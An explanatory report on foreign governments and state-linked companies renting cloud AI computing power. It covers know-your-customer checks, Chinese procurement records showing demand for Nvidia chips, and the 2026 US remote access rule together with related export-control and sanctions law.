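# Foreign States and State-Linked Companies as Customers for Cloud Computing Power

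## Renting computing power and why a customer's ties to a state matter

Cloud compute is computing power that a company, called the provider, rents out over a network. For artificial intelligence, it comes mainly from specialised chips, the best known of which are from the American firm Nvidia. Developers use these chips to train and run AI models. A provider may serve banks and start-ups, but it may also serve state-linked customers, such as foreign ministries, state-owned companies, sovereign wealth funds (investment funds that belong to a state) and private firms that work with foreign militaries. State-linked customers get special attention because several governments, above all the United States, restrict who may receive advanced AI chips, and a customer who cannot buy the chips can often still rent time on them.

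### How providers sell cloud compute

Few AI developers own the machines they work on. Data centers for advanced models hold tens of thousands of AI chips, and Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) write in *Governing Through the Cloud* that developers often rent because of the large upfront cost. In the simplest arrangement, the customer opens an account directly with a big provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. The customer sends programs and data to the provider's machines and gets results back, while the chips stay where they are. Some providers also sell the use of a finished AI model and charge by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Unlike a customer renting servers, the buyer gets the model's answers but no general use of the chips.

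A reseller sets up the account with the cloud provider, takes the user's payment and passes on the access, so the provider's customer on paper is the reseller. The provider learns who the user is only if it asks or the reseller volunteers the name.

Small specialist clouds, or "neoclouds", also rent out computing power. Loizeau (2025), in *GPUaaS revenue will quadruple in the next 5 years*, describes them as newer services with a small range of products centred on AI chips, and notes that they increasingly sign long leases with data-center operators. Under these leases, neoclouds own the chips but rent the building. The newsletter measuredai (2026), in *Neoclouds*, reports that CoreWeave, the largest company that operates only as a neocloud, used 49 data centers in early 2026 and leased essentially all of them. A single rental can therefore involve a landlord, a neocloud, a reseller and a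 user, and the landlord may know only its own tenant.

### Checking who the customer is

"Know your customer" (KYC) rules began in finance as a defence against money laundering and the funding of terrorism (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025). In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government apply similar rules to cloud compute. They pointed out that American providers had no duty at the time to verify a customer's identity before giving access to advanced AI chips.

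When a trading company in Singapore asks a cloud provider for fifty AI servers, the provider first identifies the customer by asking for its legal name, registration number and address, who signs for it, and how it plans to use the servers. It then verifies the answers against sources the customer does not control, such as the company register. Next it looks for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the customer, directly or through other companies. If the customer is linked to a state, the chain of ownership or control may end at a ministry or state fund instead. The provider screens all these names against government lists, most importantly the Entity List, on which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) puts foreign parties that may not receive US-controlled items without a licence. After the sale, it monitors the account by comparing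 actual use with declared use, and it repeats the earlier checks when the owners change.

Heim and colleagues argue that a cloud provider could probably use its billing records and basic technical data on how its hardware runs to work out whether a customer is training a large model and how much computing power the training has used. The provider can therefore catch a customer who claimed to run a web shop but is running thousands of chips at full load for weeks. Without direct access to the customer's code and files, however, it cannot see what data went into the training or what the model is for. This limit matters a good deal for customers with military ties, because the provider has much less chance of telling a model that sorts medical images from one that sorts satellite images of airfields, and depends on knowing who the customer is to do so.

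### Three separate worries

**Military or intelligence use.** In its annual report of November 2026, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, said that China's military was seeking advanced Nvidia chips for AI-enabled weapons, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). The chips would speed up weapons research or handle targeting and data at a headquarters, and would rarely sit inside a weapon. Even a small order can be a concern, because some of this work needs few chips. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, told Bloomberg that one server with eight chips would be enough to adapt a leading Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone may download) for cyber operations or autonomous weapons. The concern covers armed forces, intelligence services, defence universities, arms makers and private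 firms that supply them.

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but for years Chinese companies could still rent the same chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (WilmerHale, 2026) quotes this advice and explains how far BIS has since moved from it. In August 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that BIS was mapping how Chinese AI firms legally rented Nvidia chips abroad. In November, BIS issued its remote access rule, under which data centers can need a licence to supply computing power above a set threshold to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries.

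This worry depends on how much the customer rents and on where it or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) has its headquarters. A wholly private Chinese firm raises it as much as a state-owned one. Small rentals barely raise it. Egan and Heim thought that a Chinese entity would gain no strategic advantage from using a few restricted chips. They also opposed a blanket ban on cloud access, and their reason still holds. A provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any moment, whereas nobody can recall an exported one.

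**Training powerful models unseen.** A state could quietly build a very capable model by renting computing power in another country, perhaps under several names. A government that learns of the model only on its release has lost the chance to assess it or to prepare. BIS addressed a narrower version of this concern in May 2025. It warned that supplying advanced chips or services to data centers that train models for companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries is a red flag for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, and that the supplier has to resolve it (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). Only very large customers can raise the concern about unseen training, and they need not come from a hostile country. The obvious candidates are national AI programmes and developers backed by a sovereign wealth fund.

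In China, though, the state itself probably doesn't carry out such training runs. Cole McFaul and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have read thousands of procurement documents from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. To their knowledge, commercial laboratories rather than the government develop the country's most capable models, and the PLA then takes the finished product. Their paper, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, cites a unit that asked in August 2025 for a system built on a DeepSeek model to do translation, flight path analysis and image comparison. This evidence suggests that a commercial firm with no military customers when it rents chips can still end up serving the PLA with a model it trains on them.

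A finance ministry that rents servers for tax records, in a country under no embargo, raises none of these worries. Databases run on ordinary processors, so renting gives the ministry no access to restricted chips that it could not buy. Its work is civilian and uses far less computing power than training a large model takes. The provider still has to confirm that the customer is the finance ministry, and should reconsider if the customer starts to ask for hundreds of AI chips or the account turns out to serve the security service.

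### Evidence from Chinese procurement records

Most public evidence of demand comes from China, because Chinese public bodies publish what they want to buy. A tender is a request for bids and an award names the winning supplier, but neither proves that the buyer received anything.

In 2024, Reuters made the first detailed study of such records for cloud services. Its reporters reviewed more than 50 tender documents from the preceding year and found at least 11 state-linked Chinese entities that had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Four of them named AWS, and all four went through Chinese intermediaries rather than directly to Amazon, according to *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*, VOA's full reprint of the story. The table follows the list of buyers that Reuters published with the story. The A100 and H100 are Nvidia chips that the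 United States bars from export to China.

| Buyer | What it sought | Sum in yuan | How far the evidence goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | AWS account for A100 and H100 servers | 200,000 | Spent, through Yunda Technology |
| National Center of Technology Innovation for EDA (chip-design software) | Overseas AWS account to use the AI model Claude 3 | 600,000 | Spent, by its own account |
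| Zhejiang Lab | AWS computing for its own language model | 184,000 | Lab says it did not go ahead |
| Fujian Chuanzheng Communications College | AWS account with access to A100 clusters | 85,000 | Spent; AWS says the service used no restricted chips |
| University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), Suzhou institute | 500 servers with eight A100s each | Not given | Awarded; cloud provider unknown |
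| Tsinghua University | 10 or more servers with eight A100s each | Almost 500,000 | Awarded |
| Southern University of Science and Technology | Four months on one server with eight A100s | 196,000 | Bought |
| China National Knowledge Infrastructure (academic database) | Three-year account with A100 computing | Not given | Awarded |
| China Coal Research Institute | Four A100 servers | Not given | Tender only |
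| Sichuan University | 40 million tokens of OpenAI models on Azure | Not given | Supplier named |
| Chongqing Changan Automobile | OpenAI accounts on Azure | Not given | Tender only |

The four buyers that named AWS account for a total of just 1,069,000 yuan (about $150,000), including the purchase that Zhejiang Lab says it dropped. Only Shenzhen University's 200,000 yuan ($27,996) is undisputed spending on restricted chips on Amazon's servers. USTC made the one large request, for what amounts to 4,000 chips, but Reuters could not find out whose cloud was involved. The institute published that request in March 2024 and the award followed in April. The Commerce Department put the university on the Entity List in May, so a provider that screened the name on the day of the award would not have found it on the list.

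Several of the buyers gave no purpose. Reuters' account does not tie any of the eleven purchases to military work, although the United States listed USTC over quantum technology that could help China's military and over its part in developing nuclear programmes. Renting was then legal under American rules for both the buyers and their suppliers. The study is good evidence that Chinese public institutions wanted restricted chips and knew how to ask for them through a middleman, but weak evidence of how much computing power they obtained.

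The largest set of records on military buyers comes from WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. Its analyst John Costello reviewed more than 3,800 purchasing records from China's armed forces and government bodies, dated 2019 to 2025. The buyer or supplier named a specific AI chip model in more than 540 of them, according to WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The A100 accounts for 177 of these. The buyers come from every major branch of the Chinese military, and their 374 suppliers range from listed companies to one-person shells. The National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the Entity List since 2015, awarded the biggest contract to the distributor Digital China, for a cluster of 474 machines at 395.99 million yuan (roughly $55 million).

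That contract was for hardware. The important evidence on renting is a 20-million-yuan agreement (about $2.8 million) that let the Joint Logistics Support Force, the PLA's supply and medical arm, buy machine-hours from Paratera, a company that pools computing power and resells it. The chips stay in a commercial data center inside China and the military sends its work there as a computing job, so customs officers have no shipment to stop.

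The headline on WireScreen's announcement claims more than its records support. The records show suppliers agreeing to deliver on the military's terms but do not show final delivery, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). Costello still told the paper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. He is very likely right that some of it arrived, since suppliers are unlikely to have filled none of so many awards over so many years. Costello also found failed tenders that the buyer had to post again, which suggests that the others did not fail. The records do not show how many chips reached the army. A later count, in The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026), found that 23 of Nvidia's listed Chinese partners had won bids from blacklisted institutions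 with military ties. It used WireScreen's own database, so it adds detail but is not independent confirmation.

Buying chips outright is still the most common way the PLA seeks American computing power, judging by the documents that McFaul and Bresnick read. Only a few of those documents asked for cloud access. One, from July 2024, called for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer and required a supplier able to provide A100s or the older V100s. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot assess the scale of the PLA's use of American chips. Many of the documents they read require domestic technology.

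In June 2026 Bloomberg published a review of procurement records, which The Straits Times carried as *Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military*. Bloomberg found that at least seven Chinese universities that support the armed forces or the defence industry were trying to buy or lease the H200, the most powerful Nvidia chip that Washington had ever allowed for sale to China. Two of them, Beihang University and Northwestern Polytechnical University, were on the Entity List and wanted to rent the chips. Bloomberg could not tell whether any of the seven had got access, and found no breach of export controls and no sign of large orders. Many of the requests were for a single server with eight chips. Reuters had reported a Beihang tender for rented H200-level computing six months earlier, in the article that became NDTV's *Explained* (2025), and Bloomberg's Beihang case may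 well be the same one.

Nvidia answered that the Chinese military would be "silly" to rely on a few dozen second-hand chips when the country has millions of its own. That is a fair claim about totals, and it fits the many tenders that insist on domestic products, but it does not address Deng's point about the single server. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department official, told Bloomberg that buyers issue tenders for Nvidia's chips because they are better and because Huawei does not make enough of its own for these buyers to bid on.

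Firmer evidence came on 11 November 2026, when Reuters reported that Northwestern Polytechnical had awarded five contracts that year to rent Nvidia computing power; the Straits Times' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* gives the details. Two contracts came from the cybersecurity school, apparently the one that Bloomberg had found looking for H200s. They cost 441,700 and 441,000 yuan, and each gave the school seven months' use of servers with eight H200s to adapt and train AI models. Another institute of the university rented at least 24 A100s for 375,000 yuan to simulate structures and fluid flow, which both civil engineers and missile designers do routinely.

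In October the university's management school bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan. Eight would cost about 3.5 million at that price, eight times the seven-month rent, so a laboratory with a short project has good reason to rent even when it can find chips to buy. A separate award for another Chinese university listed the H800, which Washington also bars from export to China, at 10 yuan per chip-hour. At that rate the logistics force's agreement with Paratera would cover about 230 chips running continuously for a year.

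These awards make access likely, though not certain, because Chinese law requires public buyers to verify that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner. The winners were little-known Chinese technology firms, and Reuters found few details about where their chips came from or where the rented servers were. If any of the servers were abroad, the provider running them probably listed one of those firms as its customer, and would have had to ask whom the firm was buying for.

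## What the law requires when a customer is linked to a foreign state

American law on renting AI chips grew out of export controls, which cover goods, software and technology that leave the United States or change hands abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets these controls in the Export Administration Regulations. In an advisory opinion of January 2009, BIS said that the regulations do not cover rented computing power, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also said that the regulations did not cover a company letting people abroad use a program on its American server, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

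The opinion meant that a provider did not need a licence solely because of a customer's nationality. Even the Entity List changed little, since it restricts sending items to a listed party but not performing services for it.

### The 2024 proposal to identify foreign customers

The first attempt to make American cloud providers identify their foreign customers was a cybersecurity measure. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write identification rules, because foreign hackers were renting American servers and disappearing before investigators could trace them. In October 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI extended the effort to the training of large AI models. The department combined the two in a rule it proposed in January 2024, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*.

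The proposal would have required every US provider to keep a written customer identification programme. Providers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and internet addresses, verify the customer's identity, and do the same for its beneficial owners. A beneficial owner was an individual who exercised substantial control over the customer or who owned or controlled at least 25 percent of it.

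That definition suits a private company better than a state-linked one. No individual owns 25 percent of a ministry, or of a power company whose shares all belong to a government, so the ownership test would identify nobody. The provider would have had to use the substantial control test instead and record a minister or a chairman. The proposal did not require it to ask which state the customer was linked to.

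A US provider would also have had to ensure that its foreign resellers ran their own identification programmes, give the department a copy of a reseller's programme within ten days of a request, and drop any reseller that failed to comply. The provider would have had to report, within 15 days, any deal in which a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The department could then have barred or restricted accounts from particular countries or persons.

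The comment period closed in April 2024, and the department appears never to have issued a final rule. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order on which the training reports rested, but the 2021 order remained. A bill introduced in June 2026 also suggests that no reporting duty is in force. The Cloud Security Act, from congressmen Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, would allow cloud providers to voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Providers would hardly need that permission if they were already required to report. It therefore seems that there is still no general rule requiring an American provider to verify who is renting its chips, a gap that Egan and Heim described in 2023.

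### Section 744.24, step by step

The remote access rule covers only advanced chips, so it is narrower than the 2024 proposal, but it can require a licence where the proposal would have required a record. BIS released it on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later on publication in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette. Because it is an interim final rule, it binds companies immediately while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule's main provision is a new section 744.24 of the regulations.

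The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence for some exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country of advanced AI chips, servers that contain them, and related software and technology. A company needs one if it has "knowledge" that the items are going to a data center abroad that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance) of access to or for covered companies. No licence exception applies, and BIS decides each application case by case, as a blog post in the National Law Review (2026) explains. BIS has therefore restricted the chips and made later renting part of the test, without declaring that renting is itself an export.

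A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a Country Group D:5 country. The group has 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). Hong Kong counts as part of China, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes.

The words "to or for" also cover customers from elsewhere who act for a covered company. BIS says in the preamble that they apply when an exporter has reason to know that a customer outside the group is training AI models for a D:5 company, taking part in such training, or providing models to one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the passage. The rule uses "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier rules had "AI". Read literally, the language on providing models could cover a French developer that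 sells its finished model to a Chinese bank. BIS may not intend that, but a provider with such a customer would do well to ask BIS.

It takes 758 H100s to reach the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, counting a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. The A100 row below uses the same calculation, with a TPP of 4,992. The National Law Review's blog post gives the figures for newer products.

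| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758, or 95 servers of eight |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This is little computing power by the industry's standards. Ninety-five H100 servers, at roughly 10 kilowatts each, draw about one megawatt. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS directed exporters' attention to data centers above ten megawatts. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and BIS never enforced, would have let each customer buy 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence. A developer with enough time could still do substantial training below the threshold. DeepSeek reported that the main training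 run of its V3 model in 2024 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. On 757 such chips, the run would take about five months.

However, the threshold looks high compared with the requests in Chinese procurement records. One server with eight H200s has a TPP of 126,656, about 1 percent of the threshold. The 4,000 A100s that USTC's Suzhou institute requested total almost 20 million, and no other request of known size on Reuters' list would have come close to the threshold, wherever the chips were located. Most of the renting that researchers have documented is too small to trigger section 744.24 by itself.

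According to WilmerHale, the threshold applies to the combined access that all companies within the rule's scope receive at a data center, so ninety-five Chinese customers with one H100 server each reach it together. TPP measures speed, not hours of use, so a thousand H100s rented for an afternoon appear to count the same as a thousand rented for a year.

The operator must add up capacity across data centers that share resources and workloads as one pool, whether the link is physical or digital. A provider cannot stay below the threshold by giving a Chinese customer 400 H100s in Oslo and 400 in Madrid if the two sites work as one.

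Under the regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking. BIS expects the supplier to obtain the foreign data center's checks on its customers and to be able to produce them. The checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or a D:5 country. A data center that refuses, or cannot provide enough information, raises a red flag. BIS then presumes that the supplier knows of the forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

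Suppose a server maker wants to sell 200 H100 servers to a data center in Norway and asks the operator who will use them. The operator answers that a company in Shenzhen will rent 60 and a company in Singapore 50, and the operator's file shows that the Singapore company belongs to a group with headquarters in Hangzhou. Together the two companies will have 880 chips, or 13.9 million TPP, and the sale needs a licence. If the operator instead says its contracts forbid it to name customers, the server maker is presumed to know that the customers are ones that make a licence necessary, and it should not ship until it has a better answer.

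If all the customers are Norwegian, the seller may ship the servers without a licence, but must tell the buyer, in writing or otherwise, that a later change to the restricted use will need BIS's permission. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) cites section 744.24(e) for this notice requirement. The seller must also tell the buyer to follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance.

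Law firms describe the ownership test slightly differently. In the operative text, as most of them quote it, the test depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) includes any entity that persons in a D:5 country own or control. Holland & Knight reads the note on customer checks as extending "ultimate parent" to cover control as well as ownership. If a provider finds that a customer is under Chinese control but has no Chinese parent, it should treat the point as unsettled and get advice before counting the customer as outside the rule.

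**Duties of the data center operator.** If the Norwegian operator takes on enough Chinese customers after the sale to pass the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", and the operator needs a licence even though no chip has moved. WilmerHale points out that this applies to anyone who holds or is responsible for the hardware, even an operator that had no part in importing it, and that American companies get no exception for their data centers abroad. A provider with foreign sites therefore needs to keep a running total of the TPP it rents to covered companies and update it when a customer changes owners.

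To continue providing "significant" computing power to covered companies, a data center that was already doing so must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date. Counting from 19 November 2026, that period ends on 17 February 2027. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not define "significant", though it seems to mean the 12,000,000 threshold, and does not identify which prohibition the licence would exempt a provider from. Providers have had trouble starting. In a Financial Times story that CNA carried as *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, an executive at a cloud company said, "There's this new rule but no guidance on execution."

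**The recommender exception.** Section 744.24 does not apply when the computing power serves only a "commercial recommender system", a tool that only ranks, filters or suggests commercial products, services or content. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. A shopping site's suggestions or a video app's feed could qualify, but a system that generates new text or images cannot. To use the exception for its feed, a Chinese internet company would therefore have to run its chatbot on separate computing power. The exception will rarely help government bodies because their work is seldom commercial.

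The rule also requires suppliers to have a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of how a data center uses them. BIS sees a high risk of diversion in these countries. Suppliers don't need the licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. Another licence rule covers the United Arab Emirates.

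### The older section 744.23 and the test of more than half

A data center far below 12,000,000 TPP can still be subject to export controls, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also reinterpreted a rule from 2023. Section 744.23(a)(3) requires a licence to send advanced AI hardware anywhere abroad "for an entity" that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. The wording dates from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in which the agency argued that China was using AI to try to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

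Suppliers long disagreed about how broadly those words applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS said in guidance on chip purchases that the requirement had applied since 2023 to Chinese companies and their subsidiaries in every destination outside the United States, Quartz (2026) reported. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said that Chinese subsidiaries abroad had been buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences, "very likely at scale", according to a Reuters story on GMA Network.

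In the preamble of the November rule, BIS extended the argument to renting. It wrote that the control "is not, and has never been" limited to cases in which the Chinese company receives the hardware. BIS reads a shipment as also being "for" such a company when the company buys the hardware directly or indirectly, or when it rents more than half of the data center's total computing power, which makes it the "exclusive or primary" user. BIS advised anyone who had breached the requirement to submit a voluntary self-disclosure.

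Section 744.24 uses an absolute threshold, while section 744.23 uses a share and has no minimum size. Some hypothetical data centers outside the United States, all with H100s, show the difference.

| Data center | Rented to companies from China | Section 744.24 | Section 744.23 as BIS reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chips | 60 to one company | 0.95 million TPP, below the threshold | 60 percent, licence needed |
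| 10,000 chips | 800 to one company | 12.7 million TPP, licence needed | 8 percent, not triggered |
| 2,000 chips | 700 to one company | 11.1 million TPP, below the threshold | 35 percent, not triggered |
| 1,000 chips | 200 to each of three companies | 9.5 million TPP, below the threshold | 60 percent in all but 20 percent each; unclear |

The last case is unclear because BIS refers to an entity that is the primary user, and none of the three companies is one on its own. An official enforcing the rule would probably combine their use, while a defence lawyer would argue that a single entity must be the primary user.

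BIS's reading of the words is plausible, since it is natural to say that chips in a data center built for one Chinese tenant are for that tenant. Its claim that this was always the rule is harder to defend. The 50 percent figure comes from the 2026 preamble, not the section, and BIS had told the industry since 2009 that renting out capacity was not its concern. A National Law Review blog post mocks the idea that the rule had been there all along without anyone noticing. A provider that signed a Chinese anchor tenant in 2024 has a decent defence, but its suppliers may now hesitate to sell to it, and it should take legal advice on self-disclosure before the 90 days end.

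### How Nvidia and its sellers reacted

Nvidia was already limiting its customers' Chinese business before the rule appeared. The Financial Times reported that the company had told data center operators worldwide to sell at least 51 percent of their services to customers from outside China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* reported that the limit applied only to new contracts and that Nvidia's sales staff seem to have passed it on without any formal document. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report when the news agency AFP asked, according to Yeni Safak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*. CNBC later reported that Nvidia would not sell to anyone who rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies.

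The limit matches BIS's reading of section 744.23 almost exactly, and because it adds all Chinese customers together, it avoids the puzzle of the three tenants. But it gives no protection under section 744.24. An operator with 10,000 H100s that kept to the 49 percent limit could still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times the threshold.

Since 16 November some sellers have gone further than the law requires. Singh, in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*, relays a CNBC report that sellers have told neoclouds to exclude Chinese companies altogether if they want more chips. This is less work for a seller than checking ownership and adding up TPP, and an operator with no Chinese customers can answer the seller's questions in one line. The neocloud then has to decide which companies count as Chinese, though the law does not require it to refuse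 a small Chinese company with ordinary work. Nvidia has also told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to the Financial Times, whose sources did not know whether the halt was temporary.

### Headquarters count, state ownership does not

Neither section mentions state ownership. A ministry in Beijing, a state-owned bank in Shanghai and a private games studio in Shenzhen are all headquartered in China, so the chips they rent count toward the same total. Lawyers' summaries of section 744.24 use both "companies" and "entities", so someone could argue that a ministry is not a company. But section 744.23 uses "entity", and leaving the ministry out would be reckless.

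A Saudi sovereign wealth fund, a French state-owned utility and the Indian foreign ministry are not covered companies, however many chips they rent. Their rentals count only if they are acting for a covered company, for example if the fund's AI developer trains a model for a partner in China. Their data centers may need licences for other reasons, mainly location, but not because of the customer's tie to its state.

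Under the same test, the provider's first question is where the customer's ultimate parent, rather than the company signing the contract, has its headquarters. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group counts as Chinese, whether the state or the founder owns its parent. BIS says it had "corporate restructurings or spinoffs" in mind when it asked for checks on control, so moving the head office on paper should not take a customer out of the rule. Whether the customer is a state body still matters under the separate rules on sanctions and military ties.

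One of these other rules covers chips inside China. In January 2026 BIS published its conditions for licensing exports of certain chips there. Among other things, the recipient must screen its remote users and keep out unauthorised ones, such as parties that BIS's end-user rules prohibit (Federal Register, 2026). Northwestern Polytechnical University, which rented H200s, is on the Entity List. If the servers were in China and their owner had bought them under such a licence, the owner should have kept the university out. If the servers were smuggled in, the breach happened then, before the university rented them.

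### Data centers on American soil

Sections 744.23 and 744.24 apply to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so they do not cover chips that stay in data centers in the United States. A state-owned company from China can therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering either section, although the same contract in Norway would need a licence. The Cloud Security Act's sponsors complained about this gap in June 2026, saying that adversaries could rent from American clouds the chips they could not buy.

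Other rules still apply there, and for these the identity of a state customer matters more than its headquarters.

Under sanctions run by the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), US persons, a term that includes companies and anyone on American soil, generally may not provide services, including cloud compute, to a party that OFAC has blocked or to a company at least half owned by blocked parties. The programmes for Iran, Cuba and North Korea bar most dealings with those countries, including their governments. In 2024 the Treasury also barred US persons from supplying people in Russia with certain cloud services for business-management and design software. OFAC can impose civil penalties on a provider that did not know it was serving a blocked party, a stricter standard than BIS's, which depends on knowledge. China is under no country-wide embargo, and most Chinese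 ministries and state-owned companies are not blocked.

Section 744.6 of BIS's regulations also restricts what US persons do, even when they export nothing. Without a licence, they may not knowingly support a military-intelligence end user in China, Russia or several other countries. Support includes performing any contract or service that they know may assist such a user. The same restriction applies to work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on missiles. An American provider that learned it was renting chips to a reconnaissance unit of the People's Liberation Army would have to stop, wherever the chips were.

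The restriction on military-intelligence end users is narrow. It defines them, roughly, as intelligence or reconnaissance bodies of the armed forces and organisations that support their work. This excludes army hospitals and, in most cases, civilian spy agencies. After Congress widened its powers in December 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls* to extend the restriction to military end users, military production and intelligence end users generally. It does not appear to have adopted the proposal, so renting American chips in America to a Chinese arms factory may still be lawful if the factory is on no sanctions list and the provider has no reason to suspect a link to weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

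In May 2025 BIS raised a red flag over training models for companies from embargoed countries, which narrows that space somewhat. According to Mondaq's summary of the policy statement, the red flag applies to providers "wherever located", so it covers those in Virginia too. To resolve it, the provider in practice has to ask who the customer's own clients are.

### Whether BIS had the authority

BIS bases its legal case on its power over hardware. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the agency control exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and BIS has long made licences depend on what the recipient will do with an item. Its regulations count a change in end use or end user within the same country as a transfer. Barring chip shipments to a data center because of its customers is a fairly ordinary use of those powers.

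BIS's legal case is weaker when a data center imported its chips lawfully and now takes on a Chinese customer. WilmerHale argues that BIS then appears to be regulating a service by non-US persons, which its 2009 opinion placed outside the regulations. The duty to get a licence within 90 days is similarly weak, because BIS does not identify the prohibition it rests on. BIS also distanced itself somewhat from the rule, stating in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and written it, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

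BIS had also supported a bill that would expressly give it this power. The Remote Access Security Act passed the House of Representatives by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. It would amend the 2018 act so that BIS could regulate remote access to controlled items alongside their export, issue licences for it and impose penalties, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Senators of both parties sponsored a companion bill, but by mid-November the measure had been stuck in the Senate for ten months. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three other chip bills, but not this one, to the annual defence act. If the Remote Access Security Act does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

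Courts usually give little weight to a bill that Congress did not pass. But an agency that asked for a power and then acted as though it already had it is in a more awkward position, and a company facing a penalty would surely raise the point. Few providers will want to be the test case, though. The 2018 act exempts BIS from most of the usual procedures for challenging federal agencies, which makes it hard to contest the rule before BIS imposes a penalty. A later ruling against BIS would also do little for a foreign operator that had already lost its supply of chips.

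If the bill passed, it would settle that dispute and also let BIS close the gap for data centers on American soil, because the power to regulate remote access would not depend on a chip having left the country. Nvidia has warned chip buyers that the bill could expose both them and Nvidia to legal action, according to a CNBC report summarised in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access*, and said in July that the bill could have a material impact on its business.

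## Sorting customers by their relation to a state

A provider that knows where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters knows whether the November rule can apply, but it may not know whether the customer is a ministry, a business, an investor or an arms supplier. The rules on sanctions and military intelligence depend partly on this, as does the choice of documents to request. The verifier's first task is therefore to place the customer in one of four classes, or in none.

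- A government agency is a body of a state, at any level from a national ministry to a town council, whose main work is governmental, such as taxing, policing, defence or diplomacy.
- A state-owned enterprise is a business with its own legal personality that a state owns or controls.
- A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a state owns. A company it backs is one in which the fund has a large stake or special rights.
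- A private firm with military ties is a company that no state owns or controls but whose work supports armed forces or arms production.
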